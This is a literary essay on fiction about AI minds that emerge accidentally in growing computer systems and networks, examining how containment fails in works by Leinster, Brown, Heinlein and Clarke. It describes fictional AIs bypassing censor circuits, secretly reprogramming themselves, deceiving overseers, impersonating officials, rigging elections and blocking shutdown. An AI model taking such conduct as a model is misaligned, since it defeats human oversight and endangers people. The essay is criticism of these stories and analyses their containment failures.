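# Fiction about AI that emerges by accident as systems are connected, and what it says about containment

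## The idea of a machine that wakes up as parts are added

Accidental emergence is the appearance of a mind, or of general intelligence, in a system that nobody designed to have one. Science fiction has returned to the theme repeatedly since the 1940s. The typical plot involves incremental connection, in which people keep adding hardware, links, data or duties to a useful machine, such as a colony's central computer or a telephone network, each time for an ordinary practical reason. One day the system becomes self-aware. The stories call this "waking up", a phrase that doesn't explain how it happens. The best-known case is Mike, the lunar computer in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966).

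Once the machine is awake, many of these plots turn to containment, which means keeping a system's effects within limits that people have set. People can isolate the system by giving it no outside connections, restrict who may use it, monitor it, or pass laws about it. The last resort is usually an off switch, meaning any way of stopping the system, including cutting its power or its connections.

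Artificial beings in fiction are more often made deliberately than by accident. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist assembles a body from human bones, tissue and organs and brings it to life. He later promises his creature a mate but breaks the promise. *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Life*, a survey of such beings in fiction published by Literariness, connects this episode with the possibility that they might reproduce and evolve. Frankenstein can take that precaution because he knows what he has made. Isaac Asimov's robots have precautions built into their programming in the form of the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in a 1942 story. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) summarizes the laws as a guarantee that robots will never harm humans, will obey orders and will protect themselves, in that order of priority.

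Asimov recognized that this did not settle the matter. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines that manage the world economy put the good of humanity above that of individual humans and quietly take charge. But somebody in Asimov's world at least considered the danger before switching on the first robot, which nobody does when a mind emerges by accident. The machine may still have limits, but people put them there for other purposes, such as keeping children away from unsuitable films or protecting military secrets, and the plot tests whether those limits will also contain a mind.

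The category comes from critics. In their article on AI in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, David Langford and Peter Nicholls describe AI as "what would now be termed an emergent phenomenon" of complex data-processing systems. Their examples are Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" from the mid-1960s, Heinlein's Mike, the American defence computer of D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) and the program Domino in Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1977). They distinguish these from an older convention, seen in A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Ā* (1945), where a machine that assesses job applicants simply has a will of its own, as though intelligence came automatically with the engineering.

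The category has no sharp boundary. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry lists Mike alongside the title character of David Gerrold's *When Harlie Was One* (1972), though Harlie's builders set out to make a mind. Langford and Nicholls's list omits two early examples, Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) and the film *The Invisible Boy* (1957). The cases discussed here are also a selection, from a list that continues at least to Charles Stross's novels of the 2000s.

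### Three forms

What people connect differs from story to story, and with it the place where an off switch would have to go.

In some stories, a single machine wakes up as people add to it, like Mike in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and the computer in *The Invisible Boy*. James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) is a variation in which the characters deliberately provoke a system to find out whether they could still switch it off. Such a machine is in one place, so someone could in principle walk in and cut the power, but that would also stop other systems that depend on it.

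In other stories, people connect machines that already exist. Brown's characters link all the computers in the universe, and Clarke's link the world's telephone exchanges. In Jones's novel, the American defence computer Colossus connects with its Soviet counterpart, although this is a borderline case of accidental emergence because its builders wanted a machine that could make decisions. In Robert Sawyer's WWW trilogy, which began in 2009, a mind forms in the World Wide Web. Cutting the links is the obvious remedy, but it would be hard to do because they have many owners, some of them rival governments.

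In other stories, a program grows across a network that other people built. Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) follows one through linked mainframes. Budrys's program Domino starts as a utility for getting free telephone calls and ends as the self-aware overseer of the world's communications. Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981) and William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011) are later examples. Such a program isn't housed in one place, and switching off any one computer leaves the others running.

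### Why the idea came easily after 1945

ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, filled a large room with racks holding some 18,000 vacuum tubes. More computing power required more racks, and by the early 1960s a single airline-reservation system contained half a million transistors. Franklin traces the colossal computers of the period's fiction directly to the size of the real ones, and notes that writers sometimes concentrated the computing of a whole society in one central machine. Few of them expected computers to shrink. The *Computers* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records that John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959) still has programs on punched cards in 2044, and that in Howard Fast's "The Martian Shop" (1959) a computer in a six-inch cube is beyond any foreseeable human technology. Writers who assumed that computers improved by getting bigger could easily imagine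 one big enough to think.

Scientists had meanwhile made it respectable to compare machines with brains. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the nerve cell as a unit that either fires or does not, and in 1945 John von Neumann used their notation to describe the design of a stored-program computer. Like the modelled nerve cell, a relay or a vacuum tube is either on or off, so anyone could compare the number of switches in a machine with the number of cells in a brain, though the comparison may not be meaningful.

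Networks were familiar too. Automatic telephone exchanges already used relays to route calls, and from 1951 some American callers could dial long-distance numbers without an operator. The telephone companies had in effect built a continent-sized machine one exchange at a time, without anyone designing the whole. From 1958 the US Air Force's SAGE air-defence system sent radar data over telephone lines to a chain of very large computers, so writers had to invent little to tell a story about linked machines that controlled weapons.

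The writers seldom explained how a mind would form. Langford, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Internet* entry, is rather dismissive of the "vague sense that sufficient connectivity could spontaneously generate inimical AIs", and he names "Answer" and "Dial F for Frankenstein" as early examples. His criticism is fair when it comes to how the machines wake up, but the early stories are much more precise about control.

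### Three early stories

Leinster, whose real name was Will F. Jenkins, published "A Logic Named Joe" in the magazine *Astounding* in March 1946. Every home in the story has a "logic", a set with a screen and keys that serves as telephone, television, reference library and accountant. According to the narrator, a maintenance man, an inventor devised a circuit that could select any of millions of others, and the Logics Company hooked it into business calculating equipment. The company then added a screen for speed and was surprised to find that it had made something new. Each logic connects to a "tank", a building full of relays and recorded facts, and the tanks connect to one another across the country.

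In Leinster's story, the logics are connected gradually, but the mind comes from a manufacturing fault. One logic, a household appliance, leaves the assembly line with a deviation too small for precision gauges to measure, passes the regular tests and goes to a family named Korlanovitch. The narrator later calls it Joe. When the family leaves it switched on one Sunday, Joe explores the tank, where its connection gives it access to the country's records, and rearranges the relays so that every logic offers to answer any question. Joe has no grudge against humanity. In the narrator's words, "He wants to work right."

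The ordinary safeguards fail quickly. Factory inspection has already missed the fault. The network's censor circuits normally refuse improper questions with the message "Public Policy Forbids This Service", but Joe bypasses them because they hamper the service. A maintenance man jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife and receives a recipe for a poison that will not get him convicted. A fourteen-year-old learns to counterfeit money. There are fifty-four more robberies than usual in the next twenty-four hours. Technicians at the tank try to block the dangerous data by hand, starting with information on high explosives, while other circuits are still shifting money from bank to bank.

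The narrator then demands that they shut down the tank. The technician answers hollowly that for years it has done the computing for every business office, distributed ninety-four per cent of telecast programmes, handled all person-to-person calls and recorded every business agreement. "Logics *are* civilization!" he says. E. M. Forster had imagined a similar dependence in "The Machine Stops" (1909), where civilisation ends when its central machine breaks down. Leinster adds a good reason to stop the machine, but his characters depend on it too much to do so.

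Turning off a single set is enough to stop the new service. On Sunday evening the tired Mr Korlanovitch switches his off, and the service vanishes from every screen without anybody knowing why. On Monday his children turn the set on again. The narrator works out that only a logic can close relays in the tank, so a logic must be responsible. He goes to a coin-operated set in a restaurant and asks where to find the one logic capable of such planning. Logics cannot lie, and the screen gives him the address. He replaces the Korlanovitch set, Joe, with a spare and locks it in his cellar.

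Containment succeeds here, but under favorable conditions. The whole problem is confined to one machine that can be unplugged, and the narrator learns its correct location from the network. The ending is still uneasy. He won't return Joe to the company, because somebody might salvage the odd part and start everything over again. But he hasn't destroyed Joe either, since Joe could make him a couple of million dollars or tell him how an old man might avoid being old. The remaining risk is that the narrator could turn Joe back on.

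Brown's "Answer" is barely a page long. An engineer named Dwar Ev solders the final connection, then throws a switch that joins the computing machines of ninety-six billion planets. His colleague Dwar Reyn asks whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

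The engineers make the final connection on purpose, in a public ceremony, and only the result is an accident. Their one control measure is the off switch, and their approach leaves it little chance of working. They connect everything at once, without first trying it on a dozen planets, so they learn what they have made only when it is complete. The machine can also interfere with the switch. Brown's lightning is a joke that the wiring can't explain, but the timing is a serious problem because nobody had a reason to use the switch until the machine could stop them.

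*The Invisible Boy*, a children's film that MGM released in October 1957, features a similar machine. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, the film's malign supercomputer is probably the first fully aware one in the movies. The computer in an earlier film, *Gog* (1954), murdered scientists, but a foreign power was controlling it.

The machine belongs to a mathematical institute, where its designer, Dr Tom Merrinoe, assures visitors from the Pentagon that it cannot act independently. Accounts of the film differ on how the machine acquired a mind. In the synopsis on *The Invisible Boy*, a page from the American film channel TCM, Merrinoe blames changes in the computer's design that enabled it to achieve "a true personality", but the synopsis doesn't specify who made them. In *The Invisible Boy* (2008), a post on a blog about classic science-fiction films, Merrinoe goes back through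 old program cards and discovers that the computer has secretly altered itself seven times over 29 years. Theme Ontology's *The Invisible Boy story*, a catalogue entry, also describes the computer reprogramming itself into sentience.

So the computer probably steered its own enlargement, although the evidence comes from viewers' summaries, not the script. This makes the film unusual in the group, because neither human design nor ordinary human additions produced the mind. Something in the machine must have favoured the first alteration, before the seventh made it able to think. Monitoring also failed. The changes were recorded in the files, but Merrinoe read the record through only after the computer had taken his son hostage.

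Its keepers rely on restricted access. Only Merrinoe may operate the computer, and a numerical combination that only he can supply keeps part of it locked. He breaks the first rule by leaving his ten-year-old son Timmie alone with it. The computer hypnotises the boy, who repairs Robby the Robot and brings him in for an adjustment. The computer then takes control of Robby, who implants control devices in scientists and officers. It demands the combination as ransom for Timmie, and Merrinoe deduces that it plans to ride a military rocket into orbit and control the Earth from there. He never gives up the number, so the lock holds, but the access rule fails because of the people who come near the machine.

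The summaries disagree again about how the computer is stopped. In TCM's version, it shuts down suddenly when Robby will not hurt Timmie. In the blog's version, the President grows suspicious of an odd telephone call and the power goes off. In both, the computer is working again when Merrinoe comes to destroy it. It hypnotises him, and Robby smashes it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds an implicit moral that machines shaped like men are more trustworthy than machines shaped like machines. The plot supports another explanation for Robby's trustworthiness at least as well. His designer gave him a basic directive against harming people, which survived the computer's tampering, but nobody had thought to give the computer one.

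## The computer in The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress

Heinlein's novel ran as a serial in the magazine *If* from December 1965 to April 1966 (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Heinlein, Robert A*) and came out as a book later in 1966. It takes place in 2075 and 2076 on the Moon, which Earth uses as a penal colony. Some three million people live there in underground cities, most of them former convicts, political exiles or their descendants. Low gravity permanently changes their bodies within months, so few can ever return to Earth. The Lunar Authority, under an official called the Warden, ships their wheat to Earth and otherwise mostly leaves them alone.

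The narrator, Manuel Garcia O'Kelly-Davis, known as Mannie, repairs the Authority's main computer, Mike. He discovers that Mike is awake and keeps quiet about it. Later he and two friends join Mike in a revolution that wins the Moon its independence. Mike has been awake for about a year when the novel opens, and much of the book is about what people then do with him. Leinster's Joe, by comparison, is at large for two days, and Brown's machine speaks one sentence before the story ends.

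### From ballistics to self-awareness

The first chapter of Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1997 edition) explains in a few lines how the computer woke up. The machine arrives on the Moon as a HOLMES FOUR, for "High-Optional, Logical, Multi-Evaluating Supervisor, Mark IV", and Mannie names it Mike after Mycroft Holmes, Sherlock's sedentary brother. Mannie calls it "he", and critics have done the same. Mike's first job is to compute ballistics for pilotless freighters and control the catapult that launches them. This takes less than one per cent of his time, and the Authority doesn't want him idle, so its people keep attaching hardware.

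They attach "decision-action boxes" that let Mike give orders to other computers. They also add bank after bank of memory, more banks of "associational neural nets", another large stock of twelve-digit random numbers and a much bigger temporary memory. Mannie doesn't explain what each addition was for, but ordinary reasons are easy to think of. A machine that takes over the work of other machines has to command them and store their records. Associational nets would presumably let it find one item by way of another, and random numbers help a machine choose when the data don't settle the question. Mannie says a human brain has about ten billion neurons, and by the third year Mike has more than one and a half times that many "neuristors". The next paragraph reads, in full, "And woke up."

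Around 1960 the American engineer Hewitt Crane coined the word "neuristor" for a proposed electronic line that would carry a pulse without letting it fade, as a nerve fibre does. He argued that a computer's logic could be built from such lines. In the novel, neuristors are the parts of Mike that correspond to nerve cells. Mannie uses the component count argument, that a machine with as many switching elements as a brain has neurons could think. In *False Gods and Libertarians*, a comparison of the novel with a Moroccan one, Campbell (2017) points out that Mike outranks a human on this scale only if the reader accepts a neuristor as equal to a neuron. Modern counts of the brain's neurons are also several times higher than Mannie's.

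Mannie then appeals to psychologists, who assert that self-awareness appears automatically once a brain has a certain very high number of "associational paths". But paths are connections, and he has been counting parts. Fifteen billion parts might have few connections or many. The added nets would have increased both, so the mistake doesn't break the plot, but it shows how loose the explanation is. Mannie seems to know this, since near the end of the novel, in a passage that Campbell quotes, he says that the critical number "was never more than hypothesis".

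The count is only part of the explanation. The manufacturers designed Mike to answer questions tentatively when he had insufficient data, which is what "high-optional" and "multi-evaluating" mean. Mannie, who declines to define "free will", says that Mike therefore began with it and acquired more as he learned and as people added to him. Mike's emergence was accidental, but he already made choices when the Authority bought him.

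Campbell instead considers the ambiguity of English the primary factor in Mike's awakening. The Authority's programmers type their instructions in Loglan, an artificial language built for logical precision, whereas Mannie speaks to Mike in English, which gives the option circuits more leeway and sometimes produces whimsical results. Campbell also thinks Mike needed company, because gossip and jokes draw him into a community in a way that exchanging information does not. This account is persuasive about how Mike acquires a personality but less so about how he wakes, since Mannie starts the long conversations only after a strange answer makes him suspect that somebody is there.

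Mannie refuses to argue about whether Mike is "really" alive or self-aware. He says a virus is not self-aware, doubts that an oyster is, and thinks a cat almost certainly is. Among humans, he can vouch only for himself. He says self-awareness crept in somewhere along the way, and he can't see that it matters whether the paths are "protein or platinum". He doesn't mind if others prefer to think of Mike as tossing random numbers and switching circuits to match.

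Mannie has no theory to apply, so when Mike answers a question with more than the input called for, he tests him by asking odd questions for an hour. Two answers in a hundred depart from the expected output. This partly convinces Mannie that Mike is awake, but he doubts it again by the time he gets home. Within a week he is sure. Mike can't date his own waking because nobody programmed him to store a memory of it.

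*Mycroft Holmes, the First AI* (Reiss-Davis, 2005), a student essay from Brown University, suggests that Mike may be the first fictional AI whose author tried to justify its existence scientifically. The claim to be first is doubtful, because Clarke's story about the telephone network dates from about the same time and also compares a machine with a brain. But Heinlein gives more detail than Leinster or Fredric Brown, and the detail makes Mike's emergence sound like routine maintenance.

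### What the Authority connected to him

By May 2075 Mike is running most of the Moon. He still controls the catapult, but he now also controls robot traffic and advises or directly controls crewed ships. He runs the telephones for the whole Moon and the voice and video links with Earth. He handles air, water, temperature, humidity and sewage for Luna City, Novy Leningrad and several smaller settlements, though not for Hong Kong Luna. He does the Authority's accounts and payroll, and many firms and banks lease his time to do theirs. He also translates technical documents.

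The Authority gave the computer all these duties to save money. It had already paid for capacity that was standing idle, and the leases brought in income. One large machine running everything was cheaper than several independent ones, though not safer. When 99 per cent of the computer's time was free, an official who proposed giving it the payroll would have been right about the cost, and so would each official who later proposed another duty.

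The danger came from having one machine run so many systems. The payroll gave Mike access to money, the telephones gave him access to conversations, and the air plant gave him the power to kill most of the people he worked for. The Authority thought of the catapult as a way to ship grain, but it could also be used as a weapon. Each system would have been a manageable risk on a separate machine with its own keepers. Combining them also made Mike very hard to switch off. Leinster's technician refuses to shut down the tank because commerce and communications depend on it, and in Luna City the air supply is at stake as well.

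### One technician and an absurd pay cheque

The government overlooks Mike, a self-aware computer, for a year. Heinlein makes this believable by having almost everyone work with Mike's outputs all day while hardly anyone goes near the machine. The specialists who installed Mike came up from Earth on short contracts and hurried home before low gravity could strand them. The Authority's own computer staff are really programmers, who sit in an outer read-out room and enter the machine room only when an instrument shows a fault, which rarely happens. The Warden is a former political lawyer who knows nothing about computers, though he occasionally brings important visitors to look at them.

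Nobody is responsible for asking what the whole machine can now do, so it falls to Mannie, a private contractor who has looked after Mike since he was unpacked. Mannie is modest about his training, which he got during two stays on Earth of three and four months, and says higher mathematics is beyond him. But he has a set of interchangeable artificial left arms, including one for extremely fine repairs, and he regularly chats with the machine.

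The Authority first notices trouble in the first week of May, when Mike pays a janitor named Sergei Trujillo 10,000,000,000,000,185.15 Authority dollars, of which the last five digits are the correct amount. Trujillo can't cash the cheque, so he sells it to a collector. Officials wonder whether to buy it back, and they send for Mannie to find the fault before Mike overpays somebody by only ten thousand. This is sound reasoning for a payroll error, since a smaller mistake might get through. But they assume the circuitry is faulty, when Mike did it on purpose and wants to know whether it was funny.

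Infobae's *10 libros de ciencia ficción escritos hace décadas que describen el presente* (2026), a report on *New Scientist*'s choice of prophetic novels for its seventieth anniversary, quotes Mannie's remark that Mike "wasn't completely honest". It likens this to the way current AI systems invent facts with apparent confidence. The comparison overlooks that a language model's invented facts are mostly errors, whereas Mike knows the right figure for the cheque and prints it at the end of the wrong one. This makes the cheque hard to diagnose, because an engineer looking for a broken circuit would have found nothing.

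Mannie locks the door and repairs Mike by talking to him, explaining that some jokes are funny only once. This takes ten minutes, and he doesn't intend to bill for so little. Then it occurs to him that Mike's next joke might be to leave the oxygen out of the air some night, or to make the sewage run backwards. Mike has read more than anyone on the Moon, but he still needs somebody to tell him which jokes would kill people. Mannie calls him the "weirdest mixture of unsophisticated baby and wise old man". An anniversary essay by the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, compares Mike with large language models, which are also highly competent and short of common sense.

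Mannie offers a "safety circuit": Mike will describe every new joke to him in advance, and they will carry it out only if both agree. Mike accepts at once. This promise is the only check on what Mike intends, and Mannie can't enforce it or find out whether Mike is keeping it. Mannie, the only person in a position to prevent trouble, also has a financial reason to be lenient, because he plans to let the harmless pranks through and charge the Authority for correcting them.

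Bansal, a blogger, compares the vetting of the jokes to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. The resemblance is fairly close, since Mannie can't define a good joke. He takes home a hundred of the eleven thousand or so that Mike has on file and promises to sort them, and Mike will work out the rule from the examples. Campbell sees moral instruction in these scenes. Mannie appeals to Mike's sense of himself by telling him that using a prank twice makes him a halfwit, and Campbell thinks Mike learns from this what most children learn, that being funny goes with not hurting others. But Mannie's words are about reputation, and a machine could learn from them only to avoid looking foolish.

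Mannie tells nobody that the Authority's main computer has come alive. He habitually minds his own business, and he can imagine how telling the Warden would go. He talks to Mike only behind a locked door, with the voice circuits to other locations switched off. For a while he assumes that other people must have noticed too, and he is slow to realize that nobody else talks to Mike.

The Authority did take one precaution against outsiders. Mike runs the telephone system but has no number of his own, because anybody who could ring the main computer might be able to program it. This isolation lasts until Mike points out that he could talk to people by phone. Setting up the line takes ten minutes. Mannie chooses an unused number, MYCROFT followed by XXX, and makes one wired connection. Mike does the switching and then blocks the circuit so that no curious technician can remove it.

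By this time Mike is also changing his own programs. In *Heinlein got it (mostly) right in 1966*, a personal essay from 2026, Messina quotes a later passage in which Mannie says you only have to explain a problem and Mike will quickly write the program. Messina reads this as a forecast of today's AI coding tools and thinks it is unique in the older science fiction he has read, though the computer in *The Invisible Boy* had been altering itself for 29 years. Mike's self-programming weakens the Authority's oversight, because its programmers are the only staff who watch him at all, and they no longer write everything he runs.

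### Mike's part in the revolution

Mike's curiosity draws Mannie into politics. At Mike's request he takes a hidden recorder to a protest meeting, and when the police raid it he escapes with Wyoming Knott, an agitator known as Wyoh. They bring in Mannie's old teacher, Professor Bernardo de la Paz. Mike calculates that if the grain shipments continue, the Moon will have food riots in seven years and cannibalism in nine. He gives a revolt one chance in seven of succeeding.

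The human conspirators stake their lives on odds that Mike calculates and that they aren't equipped to check or dispute. The novelist Jo Walton, in Reactor's *A self-aware computer and a revolution on the moon* (2010), thinks it makes no sense for Mike to keep revising the odds and to say they will go on getting worse until they get better. A reader replies beneath her essay that the odds could well fall at each stage as the easier routes to success close.

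From then on the revolution depends on Mike's ordinary duties. Because Mike controls the telephones, the conspirators can organize in small secret cells and talk safely. Mike also designs, pays for and conceals a second catapult. After the rebels overthrow the Warden, Mike imitates the Warden's voice in messages to Earth so that Earth does not learn of the overthrow too soon. At one critical moment he impersonates Mannie.

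Mike's most elaborate creation is Adam Selene, chairman of the Provisional Committee of Free Luna. The conspirators need a leader who can speak to recruits, but they can't present the Authority's computer as that leader, so they give Mike another voice and an invented life. Campbell shows that Mike develops much of Adam on his own initiative. Mike publishes satirical verse as Simon Jester and more serious verse as Adam. In one poem, which an unsuspecting and respectable magazine prints, a dying convict realizes that he loves the Moon. Adam later acquires a video image and addresses the new congress, and he could have been its president if he had been willing to stand.

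While Mannie and the Professor are on Earth arguing for independence, Mike helps them, Wyoh and most of their allies win an election. Walton's essay for Reactor calls this rigging. Adam stops being useful when Earth sends troops, whom the colonists defeat underground. Mike and the Professor have already discussed how to retire him, and they decide that he should die in the fighting to give the nation a hero. The Professor finds a body, which lies in state with its face covered while Mike listens to the speeches.

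Mike also proposes the main weapon. When Mannie compares the colonists to David facing Goliath, Mike replies, "We can throw rocks." *Freedom Is a Sweet Satellite*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal column, explains that dropping rocks from the Moon to the Earth is cheap and easy, while sending bombs the other way is expensive. The rocks strike with the energy of atomic explosions. Mike aims them at thinly populated places and the rebels publish the times and targets, but sightseers, sceptics and religious groups travel to some of the sites and die there. Earth's ships then destroy the original catapult and cut Mike off. Mannie continues the bombardment from the hidden catapult, entering the trajectories by hand, until Earth's governments begin to recognize the new state.

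### Whose revolution was it?

Readers disagree about how much of the novel is about Mike. The Wall Street Journal's columnist says it is mostly about other matters, from natural resources to polygamous families. A rereading on the economics site Econlib treats the computer's acquisition of consciousness as in a sense the main theme. Algis Budrys, who later wrote *Michaelmas*, argued in 1968 that every reviewer of the novel, himself included, had made a mistake by not saying that the computer is the protagonist.

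The novel's revolt is fought in the name of minimal government but succeeds through central control of everybody's telephone. Campbell reports that Neil Easterbrook argued in 1997 that the libertarian ideals soon give way to rule from the top. On this view, the Professor gains access to Mike through Mannie and uses Mike's powers to steer the colonists into what they take for a popular movement. In 2008, Jason Bourget called Adam Selene a "mere receptacle" for the Professor's own beliefs.

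Campbell agrees that the Professor manipulates people but doubts that he is much good at it, since he wants as little government as possible and gets a parliamentary democracy. Campbell regards Adam as Mike at his most human, because the Professor writes no poems and tells no jokes. This seems right about Adam's character, but it does little to answer Easterbrook's complaint. Whoever writes Adam's speeches, the public is rallying to a leader who doesn't exist, and so it can't consent to anything.

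Less academic readers have noticed the same dependence. A Gizmodo reviewer complains that a nearly omnipotent Mike overcomes most of the otherwise insurmountable challenges. The Cato Institute is far friendlier to the rebels but still writes of their "unsettling dependence" on him. The novel's politics continue to attract powerful readers. In the February 2026 podcast *Why big tech billionaires are trying to make dystopian science fiction into reality*, Sheffield links Elon Musk's new interest in a moon base to one of Musk's favourite novels, evidently this one. Anyone who takes the book as a political model has to decide what to do about Mike, since Mannie, Wyoh and the Professor had no realistic plan without him.

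Greg Beatty, another critic whom Campbell cites, argues that libertarian science fiction uses frontier settings to exclude technologies that would challenge its faith in individuals over groups. Campbell replies that Heinlein's Moon is a prison run by a technologically advanced state, not a frontier. Beatty's point may still apply to the ending, because Mike is the kind of technology that would trouble a society of self-reliant individuals. He falls silent before the new state has to decide how to govern him or whether he will govern it.

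### The silence after the bombing

After the war, Mannie finds that the computer still works and accepts programs in Loglan, but it no longer responds to English. Despite repairs, nobody can reach the files that used to open to Mannie's voice, and Mike never speaks again. In the closing pages, which Campbell quotes at length, Mannie wonders whether Mike has fallen below the critical number of parts that self-awareness requires, or whether the decentralizing done before the last attack killed him. He also wonders whether Mike was so frightened and hurt that he withdrew into something like catatonia, still aware but unwilling to risk an answer.

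Mannie also insists that nothing was hurt and that Mike is "just lost", which doesn't fit well with his first explanation. If all the parts are there, the count should be back above the threshold, and Mike should have woken up as he did before. Decentralizing fits better, because parts that once worked together might no longer make one mind when they are in different places, even if nobody has removed any. If so, the way the parts were joined mattered as much as their number, and the comparison with the brain's ten billion neurons left that out.

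Campbell rejects all of Mannie's guesses and argues that Mike can speak but doesn't want to, because his friends have used him and never treated him as an equal. They tell nobody that the hero of the revolution was a computer, they let him give up Adam, his best chance of being human, and they propose no rights for him afterwards. Mike still computes launches and runs the waste water for the Free State, as he did for the Authority. Campbell calls him the last prisoner on the Moon. The neglect is real, though Mannie does grieve for him, but the timing counts against this explanation. Mike cooperates until the attack cuts him off, and damage would explain the sudden change without any resentment.

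Budrys suggested in his 1966 review for *Galaxy* that Mike may have been manipulating the humans all along to improve his own situation, which would explain why he stops talking to them once the revolution has succeeded. A reader's comment under Walton's essay for Reactor claims that Heinlein told the novelist Gregory Benford much the same thing, that Mike used the humans and then went away. The comment gives no source, so it carries little weight. Budrys rightly takes Mike's intelligence seriously, but this would be an odd outcome for Mike to seek, since he ends up with the same work and nobody to talk to.

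In Heinlein's sequel, *The Cat Who Walks Through Walls* (1985), the characters try to rescue Mike. Don't Forget to Read Book's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress by Robert A. Heinlein* (2020), a blog review, concludes from the sequel that Mike is still around, if only as the physical parts of the computer. Walton refuses to count the sequel.

Whether Mike is dead or only silent matters to anyone responsible for the machine. If he is dead, the Free State owns a useful computer, but if he is hiding or sulking, a mind that has bombed the Earth is still inside the equipment that runs the colony's launches and waste water. The only test is to ring his private number and say hello, and Mannie admits he hasn't risked it for a long time.

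### Is it a happy story?

Mike is the most likeable machine in this group of stories. The Wall Street Journal's column describes him as cheerful and closer to the AI of the 2020s than HAL 9000, the murderous shipboard computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Walton has cried over his death since she was fifteen. His charm can make it seem that Heinlein imagined accidental emergence going well.

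Heinlein's first chapter gives a less comfortable reason for Mike's friendliness, which is that he is lonely. Before the revolution he talks only to Mannie, a repairman. When Mannie asks why, Mike answers shrilly that the others are stupid, and Mannie works out that they have hurt Mike's feelings by never speaking to him except in programs. Mike likes jokes, and Mannie is willing to swap them. Mike becomes the rebels' ally because Mannie happens to fall in with rebels. If one of the Warden's programmers had been the sociable one, the Authority might have had a devoted informer who could listen to every telephone on the Moon.

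Campbell makes the best case that Mike's goodwill was more than luck. He compares the novel with *The Blue Flood* (1976) by the Moroccan writer and diplomat Ahmad Abd al-Salam al-Baqqali, in which scientists in a secret desert community build a powerful AI called Ma'adh. They feed it all human knowledge and ask it only scientific questions. One of them tells an old story about the first AI that is almost identical to Brown's "Answer". Ma'adh never tells a joke. It decides that humanity is irrational, plans to exterminate everyone with a kind of nuclear dust, and raises replacement children in artificial wombs. The hero defeats it by persuading it to take a mind-expanding "trip" that requires it to deactivate itself. Campbell concludes that both novels show a mind becoming benevolent if it grows up within a community and tyrannical if people keep it apart.

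The contrast helps us understand the two authors, but two invented machines can't show that company would make a real one kind. Even in Heinlein's plot, Mike has almost no company for much of his first year, while he controls the air. He later becomes loyal to particular friends, but people on Earth have good reason not to call him benevolent.

Walton came to a similar view when she reread the book as an adult. She writes that Mike has no morals or ideals, joins the revolution for company and human attention, and bombs the Earth with something close to sexual pleasure. By the end he controls the telephones and the elections, and nobody could have restrained him. Had he lived, he would have become a worse dictator than the Warden. She thinks Heinlein knew this and killed him. Some of her readers disagree, including one who refuses to believe that Mike could ever have turned bad. But that confidence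 depends on Mike's personality, which nobody designed and which Mannie only began to understand after the cheque.

Another of Walton's readers, Michael Schiffer, suggests an ending that nobody in the novel tries. He argues that Mike was dangerous mainly because he was secret. After the war, the rebels could have cut Mike's direct connections to heavy weapons and announced that he was Adam Selene, which would have cost him some of his following. Mike was fairly helpless without people to act for him, so he might then have lived on with much less power. Somebody would have had to list everything the computer was connected to and decide which connections to keep. The Authority never made such a list while it was adding connections, and the rebels, who had used those connections to win the war, had little reason to make one.

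## The network itself wakes in "Dial F for Frankenstein" and the WWW trilogy

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" and Robert Sawyer's WWW trilogy (*Wake*, 2009; *Watch*, 2010; *Wonder*, 2011), a mind forms in a communications network that covers the world, and nobody can point to the part of it that thinks. Mannie, by contrast, always knew where Mike was, because the computer sat in a machine room on the Moon that anyone with a key could enter. Clarke's characters lose control of the planet within a day, while Sawyer's get world peace.

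Clarke's story most likely appeared in *Playboy* in January 1965, though sources give different dates. January 1965 is the most likely because the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives it in the main part of its *Internet* entry, in a list of early examples with their first publication. The same entry gives January 1964 in a passing remark in its last paragraph. A magazine dated January 1965 would have gone on sale late in 1964, which may explain the earlier year. *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, an entry in the online timeline History of Information, gives 1961, and Sawyer has said 1963. If January 1965 is correct, Clarke's comparison between a network and a brain reached readers eleven months before the first instalment of Heinlein's novel.

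### Every telephone rings

In "Dial F for Frankenstein", a new set of communications satellites goes into service at the start of 1 December 1975, connecting all the world's automatic telephone exchanges for the first time. At 0150 GMT every telephone rings. A quarter of a billion people pick up and hear a rushing sound like the sea for about twenty seconds. Most of them assume it was a wrong number and forget about it.

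The rest of the story takes place over lunch in a café, where engineers from the British Post Office, which then ran the country's telephones, argue about the calls. One suggests that switching in the satellites caused a surge of current. Another objects that a surge would have come at midnight, nearly two hours before the telephones rang. John Williams, a mathematician, then offers an explanation that he doesn't expect the others to take seriously.

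Williams starts from the old analogy between a telephone exchange and a brain: both are sets of switches, joined by wires in the exchange and by nerves in the brain. A colleague replies that the brain has about fifteen billion neurons, far more than any exchange has switches. Williams agrees but says the world's exchanges together passed that total in the 1960s and now have about five times as many. Until yesterday they were largely separate. He compares them to two lumps of uranium, which do nothing apart but explode when brought together. He says the satellites have now joined the networks, and the result, for want of a better word, is consciousness.

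Williams makes the component count argument but corrects a flaw in it. Mannie confused parts with connections, while Williams treats the number of parts only as a minimum. His network had enough switches for years without anything happening, so on his theory the new links made the difference. His arithmetic would fail on modern estimates, which give the brain about 86 billion neurons, more than the roughly 75 billion switches in his network.

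A bigger problem with the uranium comparison is that Williams describes a threshold but no chain reaction. Uranium explodes because each splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms, and in a large enough lump the reaction feeds itself. Williams doesn't name anything in a telephone exchange that would have the same effect as the neutrons.

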